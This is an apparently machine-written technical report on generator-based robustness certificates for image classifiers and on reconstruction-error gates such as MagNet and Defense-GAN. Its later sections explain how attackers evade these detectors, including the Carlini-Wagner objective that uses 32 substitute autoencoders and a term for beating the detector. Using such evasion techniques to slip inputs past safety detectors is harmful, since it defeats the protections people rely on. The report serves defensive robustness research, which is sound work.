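# Using reconstruction error to decide which real inputs a generator-based robustness guarantee covers

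## What a latent-space certificate proves, and why real inputs fall outside it

An image classifier is a function f, almost always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a label, such as which digit or road sign the image shows, or whether a person has a beard. Classifiers that are very accurate on ordinary test images can still fail on adversarial examples, which are images someone has altered to change the label, often too slightly for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule out such failures, because there are always images left to test. Researchers in neural network verification therefore try to prove statements about infinitely many images at once, and such a proof is called a robustness certificate.

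Most certificates concern small changes to one image, so they need a way to measure the size of a change. An image can be written as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and a change to it as a list v = (v₁, …, vₙ). The ℓ2 norm, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, is the largest change to any single number. A colour image 64 pixels square has n = 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Shifting all of them by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.1, while switching a single number from 0 to 1 makes both norms exactly 1. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states the standard certificate as a guarantee that f assigns the same label to every x′ within distance ε of x. Reasons to want this guarantee include deliberate attacks and sensor noise.

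The attack budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make. It is part of the threat model, which lists what an attacker can do and know. A white-box attacker knows all the parameters of the classifier and of any defence around it. A grey-box attacker knows the classifier and the type of defence but not the defence's parameters, and a black-box attacker can only run the networks and see their outputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. A certificate makes most of this irrelevant, so what matters is which images it covers. If a statement is true of every image in a set, it holds against any attacker who stays inside the set, however much they know.

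### Putting a generator in front of the classifier

A head that turns from left to right changes most of the pixels by a lot, so no small ε captures it. Generative models offer another way to describe such changes. A generator G is a network that maps a short list of k numbers, the latent code z, to an image G(z). The decoder half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses images into codes and expands them again, counts as a generator too. The range of G is the set of all images it can produce. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed wiring the output of G to the input of the classifier and studying the combined network f∘G, whose input is a latent code. A latent-space certificate is then a proof of

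for all z in Z, f(G(z)) = y,

where Z is the certified latent set, some chosen region of codes, and y is the required output.

Even a short segment of latent space holds infinitely many codes, so the verifier (the program that searches for the proof) uses bound propagation to enclose them all instead of checking them one at a time. It starts from a simple shape that contains Z and, for each layer of f∘G, computes a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce from the previous one. If the shape is a box with centre c and half-widths r, a layer that computes Wx + b moves the centre to Wc + b and changes the half-widths to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does the same to the ends of each interval. The last shape contains f(G(z)) for every z in Z. If every point in it gives the label y, the proof is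 complete. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the shape also contains points that no code in Z produces. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input for which the guarantee fails, but it can fail to prove guarantees that hold. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the resulting guarantees as often vacuous even for robust models.

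A two-pixel generator shows how that happens. Let G(z) = (z, 1 − z) for z between 0 and 1, and let the classifier's score be x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, with a positive score meaning label y. The true score is 0.5 for every code. Box bounds treat the two pixels as independent, each anywhere from 0 to 1, so the score can range from −0.5 to 1.5. Because that range includes negative scores, the bounds can't prove the label is always y. Linear bound propagation carries expressions in z through the layers instead of ranges, so the z terms cancel and the proof succeeds.

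*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current verifiers combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. Two of the competition's benchmarks put a generator in front of another network. The results also suggest using the word "proof" with some care, because eight of the thirteen tools in the main track returned at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a counterexample, and the winner had one such case.

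### A turning head

The clearest example of a latent-space certificate comes from Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*. They worked with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes such as "bald", "young" and "mustache". They took one portrait, flipped it left to right, and used the encoder of an autoencoder to turn the two pictures into latent codes e₁ and e₂. The certified latent set is the straight segment between the codes:

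Z = {e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}.

Decoding the codes along this segment gives images of a head turning gradually from one side to the other. The classifier f has one output for each of 40 attributes and detects an attribute when the matching output is positive. None of the attributes concerns pose, so ideally f detects the same ones along the whole segment.

Ordinary bound propagation does badly here. Most verifiers use convex shapes, and any convex shape that contains a left-facing and a right-facing head also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a blur of two faces on which the detector could output anything. Mirman and colleagues tried verifiers built on zonotopes (a common convex shape, more flexible than a box), which could not prove anything useful about such paths. Their own verifier, ApproxLine, follows the bent path. A segment stays straight through a layer of the form Wx + b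 and bends only where some neuron crosses zero at a ReLU, so ApproxLine cuts the segment at those crossings and maps the endpoints of each piece. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth if this is done exactly, so ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes, which loses some precision but keeps the method sound. With this change, it could handle a decoder and detector with nearly 100,000 neurons in total.

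Even in the worst case, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stay correct at every point of the path. For the others, the detector's answer was wrong somewhere along the path. For attributes that change, the method can still bound the share of the path on which the answer is right. On a different path, which adds a moustache to a face, the answer for "no beard" is right for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the codes. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, developed the approach into GenProve, a verifier for changes such as age and hair colour.

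The turning-head certificate covers only decoded images. Its path runs from G(e₁), the autoencoder's reconstruction of the portrait, to the reconstruction of the flipped portrait. When Mirman and colleagues display their paths, they place the original photographs outside them, next to the reconstructions but visibly separate. Their general measure of consistency also uses the detector's output on G(e₁) as the reference, so the original photograph never has to go through the detector.

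Other latent-space certificates share this limit, and most of the papers state it openly. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) examines whether a network estimates the distance to a lane marker to within 0.25 metres for every position and angle of a car in a given range, and describes the resulting correctness as "modulo the learned decoder". *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a generator in the same role for camera-based controllers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that a specification of this kind is only as good as the generator's model of real-world variation, and that some mismatch is often unavoidable.

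Newer work certifies much larger networks, but the restriction remains. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use randomised smoothing. They add random noise to the latent code z many times, take the majority label, and derive a radius around z within which that majority cannot change. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of f. They evaluate it only on generated images and do not claim a universal guarantee.

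### Why a photograph is almost never in the range

Even a good generator can't be expected to include real photographs in its range if its latent code is short, because the range has too few dimensions. The autoencoders in the turning-head example have k = 32 or 64 latent dimensions and n = 12,288 output numbers. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that when k is less than n, the range of such a network, whether ReLU or smooth, has zero volume in the space of all images. Comparing k and n would not be enough without this proof, because some continuous curves, which are one-dimensional, fill a whole square.

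If a generator stretches distances by at most some factor L, and its latent dimension k is smaller than its output dimension n, then the set of its outputs has zero volume. *On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses a version of the following argument. A cube of side 1 in latent space can be divided into Nᵏ small cubes of side 1/N. The generator sends each small cube into a ball of radius at most L√k/N, whose volume is at most a constant times N⁻ⁿ. Together the balls have a volume of at most a constant times Nᵏ⁻ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as N grows because k is smaller than n. The outputs from the original cube lie inside these balls for every N, so they have zero volume. The full latent space is a countable collection of such cubes, so the set of all outputs has zero volume too.

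If sensor noise can push an image in every direction of pixel space, with a probability spread smoothly over those directions, the chance of landing exactly on one of the generator's possible outputs is zero, because those outputs have zero total volume. This argument doesn't apply exactly to stored photographs, where each number takes one of only 256 levels, but counting the possible images leads to practically the same conclusion. Sixty-four latent numbers of 32 bits each allow at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ codes, so the generator can produce at most that many images. If noise only sets the last bit of each of a photograph's 12,288 numbers to 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability, there are 2¹²²⁸⁸ equally likely versions of the picture. The chance that the camera records one the generator can produce is therefore at most 2²⁰⁴⁸/2¹²²⁸⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰²⁴⁰.

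*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (Shannon, 2020) argues that, because of sensor noise, real images lie close to a low-dimensional surface but almost never exactly on it. Its example is a generator with 512 latent dimensions and roughly 3 million output dimensions. Some researchers hold that natural images do lie on such a surface, in which case the volume of the generator's range seems the wrong thing to measure. Even then, almost all real images would fall outside the range if the two surfaces are in general position. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that such surfaces, if they meet at all, meet in a set that is negligible within each. They also trained a network from scratch to distinguish real images from the output of a generator whose samples looked remarkably good, and its accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps.

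Shannon recommends adding random noise inside the generator and at its output so that it can produce any image. This helps with training but not with certification, because if the noise counts as part of z and Z includes all of it, the statement "for all z in Z" covers every possible image. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer could satisfy it.

### Reconstruct, measure, reject

Although a generator's range has zero volume, it may pass close to most photographs of the kind it learned from, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness can pass within a hair's breadth of every point in a room if it is crumpled enough. This motivates using reconstruction error as a test, called a gate, for real inputs. Given an input x, the gate first finds a latent code ẑ whose image G(ẑ) is close to x, a step called inversion, using either an encoder or an optimisation. It then computes the reconstruction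 error ‖x − G(ẑ)‖ in a chosen norm, accepts x if the error is below a threshold η, and rejects it otherwise. After acceptance, a pass-through gate gives the classifier the original x, while an invert-and-classify scheme gives it the reconstruction G(ẑ). MagNet and Defense-GAN are the best-known defences that rely on such reconstructions.

The hope is that acceptance brings x under the certificate. Three separate questions are involved, and it is easy to run them together:

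- Is x near the range of G?
- Does the proof cover inputs that near to it?
- Does the reconstruction have the same true label as x?

If the reconstruction error is low, x is near the generator's range, because G(ẑ) is in the range and x can be no further from the range than the error. A high error doesn't prove that x is far away, since the inversion may have missed a better code. An input can also be near the range without being near the certified part of it. In the turning-head example, Z is one segment for one person, and a portrait of somebody else may reconstruct very well from a code far from that segment. The relevant inputs are those within η of G(z) for some z in Z, which form the η-neighbourhood of the certified images.

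Distance from a certified image cannot by itself show that a real input is covered, because coverage also depends on the classifier. The certificate guarantees the value of f at G(z) but not at nearby images. Suppose that near some certified image one attribute's score is 1 and responds to each of the image's 12,288 numbers with a weight of plus or minus 0.01. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction lowers the score by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.2. The score is then negative, so the detector no longer reports the attribute, even though the ℓ∞ distance to the certified image is only 0.01. The certificate is still true because it does not apply to the shifted image.

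Whether a reconstruction keeps the input's true label depends on what the two images show, not on the classifier, and ℓ2 error doesn't settle it. Suppose a reconstruction matches a portrait of a man perfectly except that his thin-rimmed glasses are gone. If the rims take up 60 pixels and each of their colour values is off by 0.5, the ℓ2 error is about 6.7. An error of 0.06 in every number of the image, with the glasses intact, gives nearly the same figure. Some images in the generator's range also have no clear label. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the digits were called "rubbish" or misread. An invert-and-classify scheme avoids the coverage problem whenever ẑ lies in Z, because the classifier's input is then one of the certified images, but it relies even more on the reconstruction keeping the true label. If the reconstruction loses the glasses,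 the detector reports "no glasses" for a man who is wearing them, and the certificate guarantees that this wrong answer is stable.

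## How a gate reconstructs an input and decides

The two-pixel generator from the previous section, G(z) = (z, 1 − z), can't produce the input x = (0.7, 0.5), because the pixels of a generated image always add up to 1. To invert x, the gate finds the code that minimises the squared distance (z − 0.7)² + (1 − z − 0.5)², which is ẑ = 0.6. The reconstruction is therefore (0.6, 0.4), and the ℓ2 error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If η is 0.2, the gate accepts x. A pass-through gate then gives the classifier the original input (0.7, 0.5), while an invert-and-classify scheme gives it the reconstruction (0.6, 0.4), which is the only one of the two images that a latent-space certificate can cover.

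For a real generator, no formula gives the nearest code, and there is no obvious choice of norm or η. MagNet and Defense-GAN dealt with these problems in different ways, and attackers later broke both. The robustness figures below therefore show only how each defence performed against the attacks its designers tried. The basic test is still used to detect AI-generated images, but Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that attackers can fool it there too.

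### MagNet: one pass through an autoencoder

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) assumed that normal images lie on a low-dimensional surface and adversarial examples lie off it. Their defence has detectors, which reject inputs far from the surface, and a reformer, which moves nearby inputs back onto it. They trained both on normal images only, so the defence did not depend on knowing the attack.

A detector is an autoencoder ae with a threshold. It passes x through the encoder and decoder once and computes the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖. The ℓ2 norm responds strongly to a few large differences, while the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences, gives more weight to small changes spread over the image. Meng and Chen used one detector with each norm on MNIST, a set of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used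 only one detector based on reconstruction error, with the ℓ1 norm.

These autoencoders compress very little. One of the MNIST detectors never shrinks the image, and its hidden layers hold three values per pixel, or 2,352 numbers, compared with the image's 784. The other narrows to 588. The zero-volume argument from the previous section requires a latent code shorter than the image, so it does not apply to the wide detector, whose possible outputs may fill a region of image space. A low error from that detector is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the outputs were confined to a thin surface.

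The thresholds came from clean images. Meng and Chen ran each detector on 5,000 clean validation images and set its threshold so that it wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of them on MNIST, which is five images, and at most 0.5% on CIFAR-10. (They describe picking the highest threshold that meets the limit. This is presumably a slip for the lowest, since raising the threshold can only reduce the number of rejections.)

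Some adversarial examples have small reconstruction errors, so on CIFAR-10 Meng and Chen added a test that uses the classifier. Let P be the class probabilities that f gives for x, Q the probabilities it gives for ae(x), and M their average. The detector rejects x when the Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

is too large. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The reasoning is that a small edit by the autoencoder should barely affect the classification of a normal image but may undo an attack.

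When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can be tiny even if the raw scores change a lot. Suppose f has two classes, with raw scores of 20 and 0 for x and 10 and 0 for the reconstruction. Both give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1, so the divergence is only about 0.00002, even though the gap between the scores has halved. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 10 before computing probabilities gives the first class 88% for x and 73% for the reconstruction, and the divergence rises to about 0.018. Meng and Chen ran two such detectors, at temperatures of 10 and 40, and allowed each to reject 1% of clean validation images.

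If every detector accepts x, the reformer, another autoencoder, reconstructs it and passes ae(x) to the classifier. MagNet is therefore an invert-and-classify scheme that applies a rejection test first. On CIFAR-10, the reformer removed small perturbations and the detectors caught large ones. Accuracy dipped for intermediate perturbations, which were too strong for the reformer to remove but too weak for the detectors to catch.

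Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet's parameters, and who targeted only the classifier. On MNIST, MagNet handled over 99% of adversarial examples correctly for nine of ten attacks, and 92% for the tenth. On CIFAR-10, the figures ranged from 76.3% to 100%. A rejection counted as a correct decision, so these figures are not ordinary classification accuracy. MagNet lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

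### Eight autoencoders and a random choice

To defend against grey-box attackers, Meng and Chen borrowed the idea of a randomly chosen secret key from cryptography. They trained eight reformers together on CIFAR-10, with an objective that rewarded each for reconstructing well and for differing from the average of the eight. MagNet then picked one at random for each use.

A test of MagNet's eight reformers left out the detectors because the attack used, Carlini-Wagner, could not handle several networks at once. This attack uses optimisation to search for a small change to an input that flips its label. It targeted one reformer, and the resulting inputs were tried on all eight. MagNet's accuracy was between 0% and 0.1% when it used the targeted reformer, between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used a different one, and about 81% when it chose one at random.

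That last figure mostly reflects the chance that the attacker guesses the wrong reformer. An attacker who picks one of eight at random is wrong 7/8 of the time, and 7/8 of 92.5% is 81%. So the experiment showed that examples made for one reformer seldom fooled another, but not what would happen if the attacker targeted all of them together, which Meng and Chen expected to be harder. Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke MagNet in its own grey-box setting the same year, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

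Meng and Chen never claimed white-box security. They reported the 0% figures themselves and gave a general reason: a classifier with MagNet in front is just another classifier, so an attacker who knows all the combination's parameters can attack it as before. They also conceded that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

### Defense-GAN: a search through latent codes

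MagNet's encoder is a fixed network, which makes it easy to attack with the usual tools. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced it with a search. Their generator came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. A GAN has no encoder, so Defense-GAN finds a code by trying to solve

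minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² over z.

Reconstruction starts from a random code z and takes L steps of gradient descent, each moving z a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The process is repeated from R random starts, and the classifier receives the best reconstruction. In principle, a clean image should come through almost unchanged, while an attacker's changes should mostly disappear because the generator was not trained to produce them.

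The same error serves as a detection test: the input counts as an attack if ‖G(ẑ) − x‖² exceeds a threshold θ. In this report's notation θ is η², because the error is squared. Samangouei and colleagues evaluated the test with ROC curves, which plot the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images wrongly rejected as the threshold moves. Detection improved with L and R, and the number of restarts mattered a great deal. When the attack budget ε was very small, the test could no longer catch attacks without also rejecting many clean images. All the attacks in this experiment came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

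x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

The attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. The formula has no term to keep the reconstruction error low, so the curves show how well the gate detects attackers who were not trying to avoid detection.

Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, later reported the area under such curves for Defense-GAN, which is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance level. For FGSM it was 0.99 on MNIST but only 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Their score was the distance between the classifier's internal features for x and for its reconstruction, because they considered pixel error a poor measure of image similarity. Feature distance may well detect attacks better, but a small feature distance does not guarantee that x is within any stated pixel distance of a generated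 image.

### The white-box results

In *Defense-GAN*, a white-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of an MNIST classifier, model A, from 99.7% to 21.7%. With Defense-GAN in front of the classifier, at L = 200 and R = 10, accuracy was 98.8% under the same attack and 98.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, model A's accuracy was 93.4% without an attack and 87.9% under FGSM with the defense. For a weaker classifier, model B, the figures were 74.7% and 62.9%.

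The paper's black-box results should have raised doubts about its white-box results. The black-box attacker built FGSM examples on a substitute network. With the same model A and the same values of ε, L and R, accuracy on MNIST was 93.1% with one substitute and 91.4% with another. On Fashion-MNIST it was 58.6% and 47.9%. The black-box attacker lowered accuracy more than the stronger white-box attacker did, which can't reflect real robustness because a white-box attacker can also use the black-box attack. True white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was therefore around 48% at most, and the white-box attacks were evidently failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

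The likely cause is the search loop. Attacks such as FGSM need the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and in Defense-GAN the classifier sees x only through ẑ. Each of the L steps depends on x and on the code from the previous step, so computing the exact gradient requires applying the chain rule through all of them. Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as a strength, noting that accuracy under white-box FGSM was higher at L = 200 than at L = 25. But the difficulty only stops attackers who need that gradient, and an attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) later cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to between 3% and 5%.

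### Why a longer search can bring the attack back

Samangouei and colleagues found that a search that comes closer to the nearest generated image improves the defence only up to a point. The table gives accuracy at R = 10 under a black-box FGSM attack with ε = 0.3.

| Steps L | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
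| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

Clean images keep benefiting from more steps. On attacked MNIST digits, accuracy peaks around 400 steps and then falls. (The fall at the end of the Fashion-MNIST column is within the reported variation.)

The search can't distinguish the picture x from the attacker's perturbation δ, because its target is their sum, x + δ. For example, the two-pixel generator can produce the image (0.6, 0.4). If an attacker adds (0.1, 0.1), the result is (0.7, 0.5), and inversion removes the perturbation by returning (0.6, 0.4). If the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1) instead, the result is (0.7, 0.3), which the generator can produce exactly, so a perfect search reproduces the whole perturbation with zero error.

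The number of steps matters because gradient descent fits some parts of an image faster than others. Close to a solution, G is roughly linear, and the changes it can make to an image split into separate directions. After L steps, the search has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − c)ᴸ of the distance in a given direction, where c depends on the step size and on how strongly the latent code moves the image in that direction. With c = 0.05, the search has covered 72% of the distance after 25 steps and nearly all of it after 200. With c = 0.002, it has covered 5% after 25 steps, 33% after 200 and 96% after 1,600. If the main shapes of a digit lie in the fast directions and part of the perturbation lies in the slow ones, stopping early leaves that part out of the reconstruction.

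Early stopping therefore works as a filter, and the reconstruction error partly measures what the filter removed. The setting that removes most of the noise also depends on the attack. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that L and R may be hard to tune for a defender who doesn't know what attack to expect.

### Invert-and-Classify, with an explicit threshold

Defense-GAN's main procedure classifies every reconstruction, however bad, and treats detection as an extra. Jalal and colleagues wrote down a version with rejection built in, and named it Invert and Classify:

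1. Run gradient descent on z to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖₂, and let ẑ be whatever code it returns.
2. If ‖G(ẑ) − x‖₂ ≥ η, reject x as "unnatural".
3. Otherwise return the classifier's label for G(ẑ).

They called it a prop for developing their attack and did not recommend it, but it is also the clearest statement of the kind of gate discussed here. As worded, step 1 doesn't assume that the search finds the nearest image.

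Jalal and colleagues based the choice of η on the quality of the generator. η should be large enough that real images lie within η of the generator's range. A poor generator therefore needs a large η, which can let an attacker move the reconstruction farther. Suppose x and x′ are ε apart and the gate accepts both. Each lies within η of its own reconstruction, so by the triangle inequality the two reconstructions can be up to 2η + ε apart. With ε = 1, an η of 0.5 allows a distance of 2, and an η of 3 allows a distance of 7. A classifier that changes its answer anywhere within that distance may give the two inputs different labels.

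MagNet's rule applies the same idea by limiting how many clean images the gate may reject. This is still a common way to set a detection threshold. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses it for models that handle both images and text, with a limit of, for example, 2%. The reason given is that a defender can't know in advance what attacks will look like. The score in that paper is a count of suspicious internal features, not a reconstruction error, but the rule works for any score.

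Conformal prediction turns the rule into a guarantee about the false-alarm rate. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied it to reconstruction errors in a simulated emergency-braking system. For example, suppose we compute the errors of 1,000 clean images that were not used in training, and the gate rejects a new input if fewer than 10 of those images have an error at least as large. If the new input comes from the same source as the 1,000 images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The gate rejects it only if it ranks in the top 10, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,001, just under 1%. This holds for any generator and any norm.

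The calculation bounds only false alarms. An attacker's image does not come from the same source as the calibration images, so the calculation does not limit what rank the attacker can give it. The calculation also does not involve the classifier, although coverage depends on the classifier.

### Encoder or search

An encoder is faster than a search because it needs only one pass through a network. Samangouei and colleagues reported that, on a graphics card of the time, a search with L = 50 took 0.14 seconds per image from a single start and 0.21 seconds from 20 starts running in parallel. The time grew in proportion to L. *PuVAE* (2019) proposed a single-pass autoencoder mainly to avoid this delay. Lin and colleagues point out that a search also needs its learning rate and number of steps tuned for each dataset and generator.

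A search from random starts, unlike an ordinary encoder, can give different codes for the same image. Jalal and colleagues found that reconstructions from Defense-GAN's 200-step search could vary a lot between runs. A borderline image may therefore fail the gate once and pass the next time, so the set of inputs the gate accepts is not fixed. If an image has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through. Fixing the random starts makes the gate repeatable, but a white-box attacker then knows them.

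Neither method reliably finds the nearest generated image. An encoder produces one estimate without checking it. A search can get stuck at a code that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best one. Restarting the search from different codes helps. At L = 100, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 raised Defense-GAN's accuracy on clean MNIST images from 70.4% to 99.7%.

No fast algorithm is likely to invert every generator correctly. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) proves that for ReLU networks with four layers, deciding whether an image lies exactly in the range is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that seem to have none. The proofs encode a logic puzzle as a generator. In the simplest version, each latent number is +1 or −1 and stands for "true" or "false". For a condition such as "a or b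 or c", one neuron computes ReLU(−a − b − c − 2), which is 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up these neurons, so the generator outputs 0 only when the latent numbers satisfy every condition, and finding latent numbers that produce 0 solves the puzzle.

A gate needs only an approximate answer, but *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows that this doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case. Under a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are to solve, deciding whether any generated image lies within a given ℓ2 distance of x takes time exponential in the length of the latent code. The proof uses artificial generators, and gradient descent provably succeeds for some shallow networks with random weights. Trained generators fall between these cases and have no general guarantee. This matters less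 for a gate, because a failed search can only overstate the distance from x to the generator's range.

A reconstruction with lower error isn't always more useful. Lin and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 by reconstructing test images and checking whether a classifier still recognised them. A direct search of 200 steps reached a mean squared error of 0.03, and the classifier was right on 44% of the reconstructions. Their encoder had a higher error, 0.10, but the classifier was right on 59%. They had trained the encoder to produce images that another network could not distinguish from ordinary generator output, whereas the search had no such constraint and could produce odd-looking images as long as they matched the pixels. Starting the search from the encoder's code and running 200 steps lowered the error to 0.08 and left accuracy at 59%. According to the survey *Image Inversion* (2025),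 such hybrids are also common in image editing because they combine an encoder's speed with most of the precision of a search.

Reconstructing an input more precisely can make a classifier less accurate under attack. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of inverting StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, in front of a classifier that detects eyeglasses. Accuracy with a search was 97.8% on clean images and 10.8% under an adaptive attack. An encoder alone was the least accurate on clean images, at 94.0%, but by far the most accurate under attack, at 75.0%. A hybrid of the two reached 99.4% and 26.4%. The three methods came from different research groups and differ in more than their use of a search, so the comparison is not controlled. The results do fit the pattern in Defense-GAN's step counts, where a closer match to the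 input could also mean a closer match to the attack.

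## Attacks on autoencoder-based detectors

Reconstruction error works as a warning sign only while nobody is trying to keep it low. An autoencoder ae is differentiable, so an attacker who has a copy can work out how the error responds to every pixel. If J is the matrix of derivatives of ae at x, and I is the identity matrix, the squared error ‖x − ae(x)‖₂² has the gradient

2(I − J)ᵀ(x − ae(x)).

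Backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients during training, gives this vector in one pass, and small steps against it lower the error.

A gate and a classifier together form a larger classifier with one more label, "reject", so an attacker can use any standard attack on the larger classifier to fool both. If the score of that label is the classifier's highest raw score plus e(x) − η, where e(x) is the reconstruction error, then "reject" wins exactly when the error exceeds η. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used a similar construction while breaking ten detectors from seven papers. Two of these were networks trained to recognise adversarial MNIST digits, and they caught about 98% of the examples from an attack not designed to evade them. An attack that took the detectors into account succeeded every time, and the average change it needed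 was only about 10% larger.

### Thirty-two stand-ins for a secret autoencoder

To stop grey-box attackers, Meng and Chen had MagNet pick one of its eight reformers (the autoencoders that clean up accepted inputs) at random. In their attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner avoided having to guess which one. They searched for an image x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·ℓ_c(x′) + d·ℓ_d(x′),

where

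ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ, −κ ),

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

The first term keeps x′ close to the original image x. In ℓ_c, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, Rⱼ is a reformer, and Z gives the classifier's raw scores. This term falls as t's score on the reformed image rises relative to the others, until t leads every other label by κ. In ℓ_d, Dⱼ is a detector's score and τⱼ is its threshold. A detector with a threshold of 0.05 adds 0.02 to the sum when the error is 0.07, and nothing when the error is 0.04. A binary search sets the weights c and d, because the image stays unchanged if they are too small and changes more than necessary if they are too large.

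The attackers never saw the defender's 16 autoencoders, so they trained 32 of their own and used those for Rⱼ and Dⱼ. An image that fools all 32 probably exploits something common to autoencoders trained in the same way, so it is likely to fool the defender's too. Carlini and Wagner also left some margin by setting κ to 1 and choosing thresholds that reject 1% of clean images, whereas MagNet's reject only 0.1%. An image that just passed the attackers' detectors would therefore usually pass the defender's easily.

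On MNIST the attack succeeded 99% of the time, with a mean ℓ2 distance from the original of 2.25, compared with 1.64 for an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 100% of the time with a mean distance of 0.45, compared with 0.30. A distance of 0.45 spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 0.008, or two of the 256 brightness levels. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner also did not tune the number of autoencoders or the margins, so the distances are probably larger than an attacker needs.

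Meng and Chen's experiment left open what happens when an attacker targets many reformers together. One image can work against nearly all of them, so hiding which reformer is used achieves little. A secret key, by contrast, protects a message because a forgery made for one key fails with the others.

MagNet's detectors and reformer also complement each other less well than they seem to. With the two-pixel generator, the perturbations that survive reconstruction are the ones that add nothing to the reconstruction error. An attacker trying only to defeat the reformer has no reason to use any others, and so evades the detector as well. Real autoencoders are curved and imperfect, which is why the attack needs the term ℓ_d.

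### How a weak attack makes a detector look strong

Carlini and Wagner's detector term becomes zero once the reconstruction error is below the threshold. A simpler objective, the classifier's loss plus λ times the detector's score, has no such cut-off, so an attack can keep lowering the error of an image that already passes the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste because the attack uses its budget on a test the image has already passed. The best λ may also change during a search, so a defender who tries a few values without evading the detector may wrongly conclude that it is robust.

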